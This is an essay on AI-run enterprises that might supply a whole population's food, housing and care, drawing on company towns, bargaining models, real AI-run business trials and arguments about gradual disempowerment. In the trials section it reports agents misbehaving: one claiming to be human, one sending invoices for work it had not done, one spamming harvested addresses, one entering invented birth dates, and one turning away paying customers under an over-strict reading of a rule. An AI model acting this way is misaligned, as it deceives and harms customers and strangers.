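# Benevolent Total Provision by AI-Run Enterprises and the Dependence It Creates

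## What total provision by an AI-run enterprise would be

Total provision is an arrangement in which one provider supplies most of what a population needs to live, including food, housing and services. The people it supplies are its recipients. The provider may be a company, a state body or an AI-run enterprise. An AI-run enterprise is an organisation in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions (what to buy, whom to hire, what to charge), whoever owns it.

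An enterprise of this kind might one day feed, house and care for a whole town or country, and do it well. A provider counts as benevolent if it aims at its recipients' welfare and has so far delivered it. This definition doesn't guarantee that the provider will continue to do so, and much of the disagreement over such arrangements starts there. Some people hold that little is missing if the food is good and the houses are warm. Others reply that people need something they can withhold from those who supply them. A third group objects to domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere in one's choices and that one can't control, even if it never interferes.

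As of late 2026, no enterprise supplies a whole population in this way. Arrangements that partly resemble it have a long history, but AI systems have only recently begun to run businesses, and those businesses are very small.

### Company towns, welfare states and utilities

The closest historical parallel is the company town, where the main employer also owns most of the housing and often the shops and services. A well-known example is Pullman, Illinois, which a maker of railway carriages built for its workers in the 1880s. A company town can come close to total provision, but its owner houses the residents because the factory can't run without their work. An enterprise that ran on AI systems and robots might house people whose work it had no use for.

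A welfare state supplies health care, schooling, pensions and sometimes housing to far more people than any company town did. Its recipients also vote and pay taxes, and they can replace the government without moving house. A welfare state rarely amounts to total provision, because much of what it gives is money. A pensioner who dislikes one grocer can spend the pension at another, but would not have that choice if the body that owned their flat gave them groceries instead of money.

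A regulated utility typically sells one service, such as water or electricity, as the only supplier in its area. Its customers resemble recipients of total provision because they cannot switch to another supplier. But an outside regulator controls the utility's prices and its duty to serve, and a dispute over the water bill does not also put the customer's home, food and medical care at risk. Under total provision, one enterprise supplies all of these, so any dispute could affect all of them. Total provision also makes independent regulation harder, because a regulator whose own staff rely on the provider for housing and food has less independence than a water regulator.

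These are differences of degree. A city could own an AI-run enterprise and hold elections for its board, a regulator could set the enterprise's terms, or the enterprise could turn out to need thousands of human electricians. The hard case is a provider that treats everybody well, doesn't need its recipients' work, faces no vote and answers to no outside authority.

### Who holds control

It matters a good deal who stands behind the AI. In the plainest case human owners keep the enterprise and AI manages it. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of real shops, already works this way on a tiny scale. At its San Francisco store, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, an agent named Luna chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Under human ownership with AI management,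 recipients still face people whom they can sue, lobby, embarrass or appeal to. AI management mainly changes how many other people those owners need. (It could also wear down the owners' control in practice, if they stop understanding the operation well enough to overrule it.)

An AI could instead act as trustee. A trustee manages property for the benefit of others under a legal duty, and courts can enforce that duty and remove a trustee who breaks it. Recipients would then have a legal claim on the enterprise instead of relying only on its goodwill. Since a trustee must ordinarily be a legal person, a human or a company would for now have to hold title to the property while the AI made the decisions. Beneficiaries can usually sue over a breach but cannot give the trustee orders, so it would matter a great deal who decides what counts as their welfare and whether anyone can check the AI's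 account of it. None of the AI-run businesses described below has this structure.

The remaining case is an AI that holds legal control itself, with no human owner or trustee above it. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, argues that the United States is well on the way to making this possible, because companies can incorporate in any state, states compete for the fees, and anonymous companies are easy to set up. Davis draws on the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who pointed out that an algorithm in control of a company can exercise the company's rights, including the rights to own property, make contracts, hire lawyers and spend money on political campaigns. An AI provider could therefore spend money to influence elections in which its recipients might be voting.

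LoPucki thinks that competition between states and the ease of moving a company between them make it virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control. Davis is less pessimistic, and suggests that corporate law could require companies to disclose their owners and directors, and could bar non-humans from being proprietors. If only one state passed such a rule, a company could still move to another. A national rule might prevent this, at least for a provider whose houses and kitchens stay in the country.

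In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) offer a more developed legal proposal that keeps humans as owners. They point out that AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so when one causes harm it may be unclear which one did it, or even how many there were. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties every action of an AI to some human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. Thick identification is meant to ensure that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved and gives it a reason to behave differently.

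Their answer to both is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Identifiable humans would have to own it, and AIs would run it. The owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions down to subordinate AIs. Only acts with the certificate would legally count as the A-corp's, and all of them would be traceable to the owners, which solves thin identification.

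Thick identification is supposed to come about by itself. AIs need resources, especially computing power, to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold those resources. An AI manager would therefore have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that shared control carelessly would waste money, lose to competitors and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave as coherent agents that respond to the threat of having to pay damages, much as companies do now, even if none of the AIs inside cares about the law for its own sake.

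That last step is a prediction about how markets would sort A-corps over time, and it depends on competition. A sole provider of food and housing would face little competition, so the sorting would be weakest where recipients depended most on the provider. The proposal is also about liability. It would help a recipient poisoned by the provider's food find out whom to sue, but it would not help one who merely found the terms poor.

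### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for what people can do when an organisation they rely on lets them down. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes exit, which is leaving for another supplier or for none, from voice, which is trying to change the organisation from within by complaining, organising or voting. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists had mostly studied voice, while Hirschman was interested in how the two affect each other.

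Exit and voice can reinforce each other, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. But they can also interfere with each other. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The most demanding shippers, who would have complained the most, moved to the roads. Their leaving did not hurt the management, because the railway could count on public money to cover the lost revenue. Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is an attachment that keeps people from leaving at once and so gives voice time to work.

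Exit disciplines a provider only if the provider loses something when people leave. A shop loses sales when customers leave, but an enterprise that feeds people for free saves money. Leaving total provision is also a big step for the recipient, who has to replace a home, a food supply and medical care at about the same time.

Voice is less simple, because people can complain both to tell the provider that something is wrong and to warn it that trouble will follow if nothing changes. A benevolent provider would want the information, and an AI-run one could probably read and answer every complaint within seconds, which no housing office has done. Voice might therefore work better than ever as a source of information. But people need bargaining power for their warnings to be effective.

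### Bargaining power and the outside option

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because one's refusal would cost the other side something. The usual way to make this exact is the solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Each side has an outside option, which is what it would have if there were no agreement. The two together can produce some joint value. Nash showed that a short list of reasonable conditions on a settlement picks out a single division, the one that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Where the joint value is something like money, which the sides can divide freely, this means that each gets its outside option plus half of what is left:

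recipient's terms = *r* + ½(*V* − *r* − *p*)

Here *V* is the joint value, *r* the recipient's outside option and *p* the provider's.

Suppose a recipient working with the provider's equipment produces a joint value of 120. Without the recipient, the provider would get nothing from the equipment, so *p* is 0. If the recipient could earn or grow 60 elsewhere, agreement creates a gain of 60, each side takes 30 of it, and the recipient ends up with 90. Now let the outside option fall to 20, perhaps because the other employers have gone or the recipient no longer has land or savings. The gain from agreement rises to 100, each side takes 50, and the recipient ends up with 70. The recipient does the same work and the provider still takes half the gain, so the recipient has lost 20 only because leaving has become less attractive.

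The equal split is a generous assumption if the provider knows a lot about the people it deals with. Davis expects AI-run labour platforms to work out each person's reservation wage, the lowest pay that person would accept, and offer exactly that. The recipient in the example would then get only 60 or 20. A benevolent provider would not do this, though it might well have the data to do so.

Now suppose machines can do everything the recipient did, so the recipient's work is worth nothing to the provider. The provider makes 120 whether or not the recipient takes part, so its outside option rises from 0 to 120 and there is no gain left to divide.

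| | Recipient's outside option | Provider's outside option | Gain from agreement | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed, good alternative | 60 | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| Work needed, poor alternative | 20 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Work not needed | 20 | 120 | none | 20 by leaving, or whatever the provider gives |

The provider may still hand over 90, or 110. Under this formula, recipients could easily be richer than they were as workers. But the provider loses nothing if a recipient refuses its terms, so the terms depend on what it chooses to give. If it later cuts 110 to 40, the recipient in this model can only accept the cut or leave with 20.

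A benevolent provider does lose something when recipients refuse, because it cares how they fare. A hunger strike can move a jailer who doesn't want prisoners to die. But this leverage lasts only as long as the provider's concern, so it disappears just when recipients would need it. The more serious limit of the example is that it covers only work. People can also withhold votes or obedience, and a provider that needs either still depends on its recipients, even if it no longer needs their labour.

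### AI-run businesses in late 2026

How close anyone is to a provider that does not need human work depends partly on what AI systems can manage, and real trials offer some evidence. The best-known series began with Anthropic's *Project Vend*. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, partnered with Andon Labs to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent, called Claudius, into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. None of the business-running agents in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in.

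The shop had improved by December 2025, when the second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) appeared. It had newer models, customer records, a display of what each item had cost, and branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks had largely stopped. After a second AI agent became chief executive, discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than adding the chief executive. The agents still made legal mistakes. They nearly signed a type of onion forward contract that US law has banned since 1958, and Claudius offered a member of staff security work at $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage.

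Anthropic suspected that many of these errors came from the models' training to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. This suggests that benevolent provision may be harder than it seems. Pleasing whoever is asking can conflict with looking after a population, because a discount for one persuasive customer has to come out of somebody else's share.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a business with human staff, a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona handled almost everything except making and serving the coffee, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Within about a month the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of it spent on setup. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee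 Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It bought too much bread on some days and ordered it so late on others that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon attributed these mistakes to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time. Once an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no memory of placing it.

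The café had not recovered by November. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Luna's shop in San Francisco appeared to be doing no better when a reporter visited in September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported no customers and fast-growing losses.

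The San Francisco shop also dismissed a human worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI manager, issued warnings and recommended the dismissal, and humans then reviewed the decision and carried it out, as Pandey (2026) noted in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. The press called this the first dismissal of a human worker by an AI manager, which overstates Luna's authority. Luna had also lost track of the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

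Agents have struggled even with online businesses, which avoid most of the physical difficulty. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had a working phone app to sell, a computer, $350 and 24 hours. It improved the code, gained five users and earned nothing. In the firm's next trial, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Revenue was again zero. One model sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done (the firm voided them), another harvested about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them, and nearly all the models were idle most of the time. Such a crude instruction more or less invites bad conduct, so the trial is weak evidence of how an agent with a better brief would treat people, but better evidence of competence.

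The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had stricter rules and stronger models. Three models each devised and started five businesses, and the results came out on December 5, 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, card payments, web hosting, email and the ability to create more agents. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

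All fifteen businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, before counting the cost of running the models. Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales, worth about $698, but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, but it sold nothing and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. The models also differed in honesty. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

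Many human founders would also have nothing to show after seventy-seven hours. AI models have done better in simulations. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. Models probably do better there than in the real trials because a simulated world is tidier. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson made a similar point to Lichtenberg, saying that AI does better when the operation is simpler and that vending machines suit it best.

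Reliability is a better test of a benevolent provider than profit, since a rich enough owner could run one at a loss for decades. When the bread did not arrive in Stockholm, customers went without a sandwich and could walk to another café. The same lapse by a town's only food supplier would be an emergency. Evidence from 2026 suggests that an AI manager can set up a small business, hire for it and keep it open with human help, but is not yet reliable enough for people to depend on it for food.

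### The human work that remains

All the physical businesses above relied on people for manual work. Baristas made the coffee in Stockholm, and Petersson joked to Lichtenberg that nobody has found a software interface for a coffee maker. In Anthropic's offices, people stocked the shelves and delivered the goods.

Machines have advanced furthest in food. Robots used to make little economic sense for manufacturers that switch between many recipes, but AI-guided robot arms now fill meal trays on production lines, according to PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026). Filling trays is only one step in a factory, and cooking to order and the last stretch of delivery to the door still depend largely on people.

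None of these trials involved building or repairing a home. The closest was one of Fable's businesses, which sold builders the energy reports they need for permits and, by Faisal's account, took in $316. Plumbing, wiring and repairs in old buildings look hard to automate because each building has its own faults. Petersson likewise says the pace is slow in other trades because the physical world is unpredictable.

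Care is harder still, though software already organises part of it. Davis describes American apps on which nurses bid against one another for hospital shifts. One nurse kept lowering her rate until it was well below a living wage. Hospitals need nurses, but one nurse's refusal has almost no effect because another will take the shift. If all of them refused, the wards would close. So even before robots are introduced, nurses can be needed as a group without having bargaining power as individuals.

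How long a provider will need human workers is guesswork. Petersson guessed in June 2026 that AI could already replace the people in a vending business, and could do the same in about two years at a company like Walmart and in about five in health care. Petersson sells AI-run businesses, and the Stockholm café has not gone the way such a timetable would suggest. But if the order is right, even if the dates are wrong, nurses and carers would be among the last people whose refusal to work a provider had to take seriously.

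## The view that good provision is what matters

Once a provider no longer needs anyone's work, its recipients lose the kind of leverage that wage earners have. On one view, this need not matter if the provision is good. People wanted leverage over employers because employers paid badly without it, and someone with good food, a warm house and a decent doctor already has what the leverage was for. In the bargaining example above, the best-placed worker got 90, while a recipient whose work was worth nothing could get 110 from a generous provider, and most people would choose the 110.

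The case for accepting total provision rests on evidence about how people fare when they don't need a job, and on an economic argument that one owner can sometimes serve a town better than two.

### People who already live without needing a job

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at Google DeepMind, brings together much of this evidence. It compares the unemployed, lottery winners, retirees, citizens of the Gulf states and spouses whose partners support them. The researchers searched databases in psychology, economics and medicine, and followed citations backwards and forwards from the best-known studies. After each round, they checked which groups or methods were missing and searched again. They prioritised meta-analyses, panel studies that follow the same people for years, and natural experiments such as factory closures and lottery wins.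 They still used their own judgement to decide what to include, and they don't claim to cover any single question exhaustively. None of these groups lives under total provision, but a factor that matters in all of them is likely to matter elsewhere too.

Unemployed people do badly, and lack of money is only part of the reason. After factory closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare state, mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher that year and still 11% higher twenty years later. But many people seem to thrive without work. Over 90% of retirees in several large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people into retirement, about 70% felt much the same as before, about 25% felt worse for a time and then recovered, and about 5% improved. The study found no group with a lasting decline, though it covered only people who lived for at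 least eight years or so after retiring.

Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the difference. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they had to stop working because of bad health, a lost job or a relative who needed care. They report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to stop, even after researchers allow for differences in health and income. Mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, whether they were doing what they wanted mattered more than whether they worked. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, worse even than those who worked because they needed the money but would have preferred to be at home.

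This helps the case for a good provider, which could offer a job to everyone who wanted one and let everyone else stop working. Many people would probably want a job, since 85% to 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. People who stopped might not need much to replace what a job had given them. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week show benefits. Memory and reasoning are harder to protect, because early retirement causes some cognitive decline.

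The Gulf states come closer to total provision. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. The jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads. Public employees in Arab countries report more happiness and life satisfaction than private ones, and many young Gulf citizens have preferred to stay unemployed while they waited for a state job. The light workloads suggest that these governments did not need all the labour they paid for, which makes the Gulf a better analogy for an AI-run provider than a coal town whose owner needed every miner.

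But the comparison is between public and private employees in the same region. It is good evidence that state jobs were better than the other jobs on offer, and much weaker evidence about how state employees would compare with people who depended on nobody. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that unusually generous pay and conditions may account for the result. Gulf employees also received money, which they could spend where they liked.

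Better causal evidence comes from the Civilian Conservation Corps, an American programme of the 1930s that employed young men on conservation projects and housed and fed them in camps. Taking part added about a year to a man's life and 4.6% to his lifetime earnings. The provision was close to total, but the men stayed for a limited time and then went back to an ordinary labour market.

Provision for everybody might even work better than provision for a few. When unemployed Germans reach pension age, they become markedly more satisfied with life, although their income and daily routine hardly change. The difference is that they are no longer expected to have a job. In Britain, unemployment does less harm to people whose partners or neighbours are also out of work. If stigma causes part of the harm, that part should shrink in a town where nobody needs to work. Some harm would remain, since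 job loss is followed by more deaths where local unemployment is high.

The studies of retirees and mothers measured whether people had the working life they wanted. A provider could grant that without giving anyone a say in how it was run, so the finding about choice is mostly compatible with total provision. But retirees typically have both a vote and a legal right to their pension, so the finding can't establish that people would do equally well with choice over their own lives and no control over the provider.

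### When a spouse provides

Marriage is a more direct test of dependence, because one spouse sometimes supplies nearly everything the other lives on. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which having their own income made women more likely to leave unhappy marriages but no more likely to leave happy ones. This is a problem for the view that people who are well provided for can do without an outside option. If the pattern carries over to AI-run enterprises, a good provider would lose few people by letting them keep the means to leave.

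The cost of leaving can be large. Lin and Brown (2022), in *The Economic Consequences of Gray Divorce for Women and Men*, used American survey data from 2004 to 2014 to follow people who divorced after age 50. Women's standard of living fell by 45% and men's by 21%. The losses lasted, except among women who began living with a new partner, and few women or men did.

Younger women also lose more than men. In the data behind *Gender Differences in the Consequences of Divorce*, women's household income, adjusted for household size, fell by about 40% in the year of the divorce, while their former husbands' rose by about 5%. The women's risk of poverty rose from about 7% to almost 45%, then partly fell back. *When Marriage Ends*, a study of older adults in Israel, attributes such gaps largely to wives' dependence on their husbands' earnings, and partly to the fact that mothers usually have custody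 of young children. Few people who divorce after 50 still have small children, so the years women spent out of paid work are a likelier explanation in late divorce. However, the 45% figure is an average over all the women who divorced, many of whom had always earned, and some loss is unavoidable because two households cost more to run than one.

Wealth follows a different pattern, with men and women in Lin and Brown's study each losing about half. *Debt Trajectories of Divorcing Mothers and Fathers* attributes this kind of similarity to the law, which often divides a couple's assets between them, whereas income stays with whoever earns it. Someone who left an AI-run provider would have no claim to a share of its assets unless the law created one.

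A defender of good provision can answer that all these losses come from provision ending. A wife whose husband stays kind, solvent and alive never suffers the 45% loss. That is true, but she has to decide whether to give up her career long before she can know whether he will. Some evidence also suggests that dependence hurts even while the support continues. Married men who rely entirely on their wives' income report more distress than men in couples who earn about the same, although the belief that husbands ought to earn may explain this as well as dependence does. The Gulf's well-paid citizens also saw their position change when governments cut subsidies after oil prices fell and often met the protests with repression.

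### Why one owner may charge less than two

The economic argument starts from company towns, which have a reputation for overcharging people who had nowhere else to shop. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended them in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *In Defense of the Company Town*. A remote mining town was too small for much competition, so without a company store the residents would probably have faced an independent store with a monopoly. The mine and the store would then each have added a markup, and two markups can be worse for customers than one, a problem economists call double marginalisation.

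Suppose the owner of a site brings goods into town at a cost of $20 a crate. At a price of *P* dollars residents buy *Q* crates a week, where *P* = 100 − *Q*. If the owner also runs the store, its weekly profit is

(*P* − 20)(100 − *P*)

which is highest at a price of 60, halfway between the cost and the price at which nobody buys. The store sells 40 crates and makes $1,600.

Now suppose the site owner sells the goods to a separate merchant at a wholesale price *w*. The merchant treats *w* as its cost and also goes halfway, charging (100 + *w*)/2 and selling (100 − *w*)/2 crates. The site owner foresees this and chooses *w* to maximise

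(*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2

The site owner's best price to the merchant is again $60, so the merchant charges $80 and sells 20 crates. The site owner makes $800 and the merchant makes $400. Together they make less than the single owner did, and residents pay more. The merchant has no reason to care that its high price reduces the site owner's sales.

| Who sells | Price | Crates sold | Sellers' total profit | Residents' gain |
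|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Site owner, then a separate merchant | $80 | 20 | $1,200 | $200 |
| Competing sellers at both stages | $20 | 80 | $0 | $3,200 |

The residents' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid for the crates they buy and what they do pay. Their gain under one owner is four times what it would be under two monopolists and a quarter of what it would be under competition.

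Courts take the effect seriously. When the US government tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, the government's own expert accepted that removing a double markup would save AT&T's customers $352 million. But removing the second markup doesn't require a single owner. The site owner could charge the merchant a fixed fee and supply the goods at $20, or admit several merchants and let them compete. Either would bring the price back down to $60. Boyd notes in *The Company Town* that companies' property rights let them keep other sellers out. If a town was big enough for two shops but had only one, the company may have been the reason.

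A single owner can also save money in ways unrelated to markups. Kwoka and Slade (2020), in *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*, list several, including cheaper contracting and better-aligned incentives, and observe that the double markup has received more attention than any of them. Under total provision, the incentives might matter most. For example, a landlord that also runs its tenants' clinic has an extra reason to repair a damp wall, because the repair saves it money on treatment.

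Tabarrok's further argument, based on wages, is stronger than the textbook one. The mines were remote, but miners moved between them and compared both pay and prices, so a mine with an expensive store had to offer higher wages to attract workers. If the store that charges 60 cut its price to 20, it would lose its $1,600 profit, but residents would gain $2,400. The mine could then pay $2,400 less in wages without losing workers, and would gain $800 overall. By this reasoning, a company store should sell at cost.

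It would do so, however, only because the miners could work somewhere else. If they couldn't, the mine would have no reason to charge less than 60. An enterprise that paid its recipients no wages would save nothing on wages by selling them cheap bread, so this argument fails for a provider that no longer needs people's work. The first argument survives, at least where recipients pay for what they get. A single AI-run owner seeking profit would still rather charge 60 than see a second firm push the price to 80, but only goodwill or an outside rule would bring the price down to 20.

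### The reply from a labour historian

Erik Loomis, a historian of American labour at the University of Rhode Island, answered within the week in *No, Company Towns Did Not Represent the Beneficence of Coal Companies*, published in Lawyers, Guns and Money. He concedes that most company towns were remote, that some treated workers well, and that an independent store might have charged as much as the company's or more. But he objects that comparing prices leaves out the control a town gave its owner over the workforce.

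Some companies paid in scrip, a private currency that only the company's store accepted. Tabarrok, citing work by the economic historian Price Fishback, claims that company stores charged no more than similar independent ones. Loomis considers this comparison irrelevant because a miner paid in scrip could not shop at the independent store. In Valsetz, a timber town in Oregon, a former resident recalled that the store sold only one kind of beer because the owner liked it, a trivial example of how residents' choices depended on someone else's taste.

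Housing was far more serious. Tabarrok argues that renting suited miners because tenants could leave more easily, and because it would have been foolish to buy a house that would lose its value in the same slump that put them out of work. That is sensible advice for a miner who might move. Tabarrok also accepts, in one sentence of the same passage, that a company could evict strikers. Loomis thinks eviction deserves much more attention, because it was common and threatened everyone who rented from the company.

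Loomis had read the logging industry's internal debates from the 1910s, in which most employers openly wanted to make money from the camp cookhouses, partly to take back some of the wages they had paid. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that stores would sell at cost to save on wages, but it fits the simpler model, in which a single owner still adds $40 to every crate. However, logging camps weren't coal towns, and the employers may not have made the profit they wanted on meals.

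Loomis also appeals to memory, citing "Sixteen Tons", the country song about a man who owes his soul to the company store. Many of the people who made it a hit had lived in such towns. But other former residents remember company towns fondly. Those of Wendling, another Oregon mill town, remember it for its food, according to Oregon State University's *Log Rolling, Ax Throwing and the Owl* (2015), and held a reunion picnic in 1988. A former resident of Buxton, a coal town in Iowa, told researchers it was a "kind of heaven", according to Reason's *The Life and Death of a Company Town* (2024). People who come to reunions or talk to historians decades later may have been the lucky ones, and a song's popularity doesn't show how most residents felt either.

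Tabarrok has the stronger argument about whether a single owner must overcharge. But eviction should worry even someone who cares only about welfare, because losing one's home is a large loss of welfare, and the company could evict people only because it owned the houses.

### What the view has to assume

Good provision is enough only if the provider stays good, and a provider could stop providing well without becoming cruel. According to Oregon State University, the timber company Boise Cascade demolished the whole company town of Valsetz in 1984. An AI manager wouldn't die and leave the business to a worse heir, but its owners could replace the model overnight. Anthropic's office shop behaved quite differently after newer models took over, though in that case the changes were mostly for the better.

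The earlier bargaining figures give a rough idea of how much risk is worth taking. Suppose recipients get 110 a year while the provider stays good and 20 a year once it stops, while workers get a steady 90. Over fifty years, the two groups come out about level if the provider has a 1% chance each year of going bad for good. That is about a 40% chance of failure over the whole period, which is more risk than one might expect to be acceptable. At 3% a year, recipients average about 65 and would have done much better as workers. The calculation favours the provider because it assumes that comfortable early years can make up for a ruined old age. It also favours the workers because it assumes a steady income, which nobody really has. The actual rate for an AI-run provider is unknown.

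The other assumption is that one can judge people's welfare without considering how much control they have. But some standard measures of welfare include control. Psychologists use the term eudaimonic wellbeing for how far people realise their potential, and the questionnaires that Chan and colleagues list for it include questions about autonomy as well as purpose. On those measures, people who run little of their own lives are to that extent worse off, however well they are provided for. Life satisfaction alone is hard to interpret because people adjust to their circumstances. A contented answer might come from someone who is well provided for or from someone who has stopped expecting much.

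Someone also has to decide what counts as good provision. Suppose an AI-run provider moves an old man from a damp flat to a dry one across town. His lungs improve and he lives longer, but he rarely sees his friends and wants to go back. If the provider uses its own measure of his welfare, it could refuse to move him back and still be doing him good by that measure.

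## The view that people need something to withhold

On a second view of total provision, the terms people get stay good only while they can withhold something the provider needs. The old man could complain to the provider every day, and it might give way. If it also depended on his work, he and his neighbours could strike until it moved him back. On this view, people have rights and decent wages largely because the powerful needed things from them that they could refuse to give, and both become insecure once that need has gone.

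Three recent works apply the idea to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because none of them can run without people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil, which lets a government grow rich without investing in its population. *The AI curse*, published in August 2026 by the New York University law professor Stephen Holmes, makes a shorter version of the case and ties it to American disputes over data centres.

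### How need turned into rights

The argument starts from the fact that states used to need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Holmes argues that once states fought with armies of ordinary men instead of a warrior caste, they needed some consent, and people who had fought for a state asked what place they had in it. Kulveit and colleagues add that states needing skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Owners also had reasons to spend money on ordinary people. According to Holmes, Henry Ford paid five dollars a day because mass production needed customers, and the rich paid for city sewers because they caught the diseases of the poor.

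AI could reduce each of these needs. If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of the tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize soldiers and police, because even a dictator has to recruit them from the population and they can refuse an order to shoot. Automated forces would remove that check. Holmes points out that some of the old dependence had weakened before AI, since professionals, contractors and drones now do much of the fighting.

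In the last step, Holmes expects the rights people already have to become favours rather than vanish, lasting only as long as those who grant them choose. The law on paper could stay the same, but powerful people would no longer lose much by repealing it.

Being needed seems to win people rights only where they can withhold their labour together and survive doing so. Slave owners needed slaves and feudal lords needed peasants, but neither conceded much. Drago and Laine themselves cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies tended towards rigid hierarchy, even though they depended on the labour of people at the bottom.

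Another of Drago and Laine's examples, taken from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, fits this better. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and economic inequality fell. Rulers had needed peasants' grain all along, but peasants with iron weapons were harder to ignore. So the history supports reasonably well the claim that people who aren't needed lose leverage, but it gives much less support to the idea that being needed protected them.

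### Where the three versions differ

Holmes's argument assumes the least about technology. It requires only that AI make elites less dependent on ordinary people, which could happen while most people still have jobs. Drago and Laine's argument depends on AI that can do nearly any job more cheaply than a person, including physical work once robots improve. Kulveit and colleagues expect the change to be gradual, without a sudden jump in what AI can do or anyone plotting it.

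They also disagree about who ends up with the power. Holmes thinks it will be the people who govern and the people who own the machines. Drago and Laine likewise expect humans to stay in charge, at least for a while, through AI companies, states, landlords and energy firms. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems, because firms and governments that insisted on human oversight would lose to those that didn't. In that case a kind owner would be little help, since competitors would push the owner aside. A sole provider might escape some of this pressure because it has no local rival, but its country would still be competing with others. Drago and Laine also see international competition as a problem for basic income, since a state that taxed its AI companies to fund one could fall behind states that didn't.

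Their worst cases differ as well. Kulveit and colleagues think human extinction is plausible. Drago and Laine fear that people could earn less than they need to live on, with nobody stepping in. Holmes worries about a society that lives on stipends and is "richer in goods but poorer in standing". This is by far the closest of the three to benevolent total provision.

### When the provider keeps providing

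Drago and Laine mostly predict neglect, with states cutting schools and welfare because educated, healthy people would no longer bring in revenue. The best they expect by default is that people will live on what they call benevolent charity from powerful actors, a possibility they give one sentence. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI systems outbidding humans for land and energy until food becomes unaffordable. None of this happens to people whose provider is still benevolent, so anyone who doubts the forecast of poverty might think the whole argument fails.

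A narrower version survives. Suppose recipients get whichever is larger, what the provider would give them freely or what they could force it to give. The figures from the earlier bargaining example then produce four cases:

| | Provider wants to give 110 | Provider wants to give 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients could bargain for 90 | 110 | 90 |
| Recipients have no bargaining power | 110 | 40 |

While the provider is generous, bargaining power makes no difference to what anybody receives. It works as a floor, and recipients find out whether they have one only when the provider's generosity drops. The argument therefore predicts that one side will set the terms and that the other will have no remedy if they get worse. It doesn't predict that they will get worse soon, or at all. (Real bargaining is messier, because a strike can sour a provider that would otherwise have been generous.)

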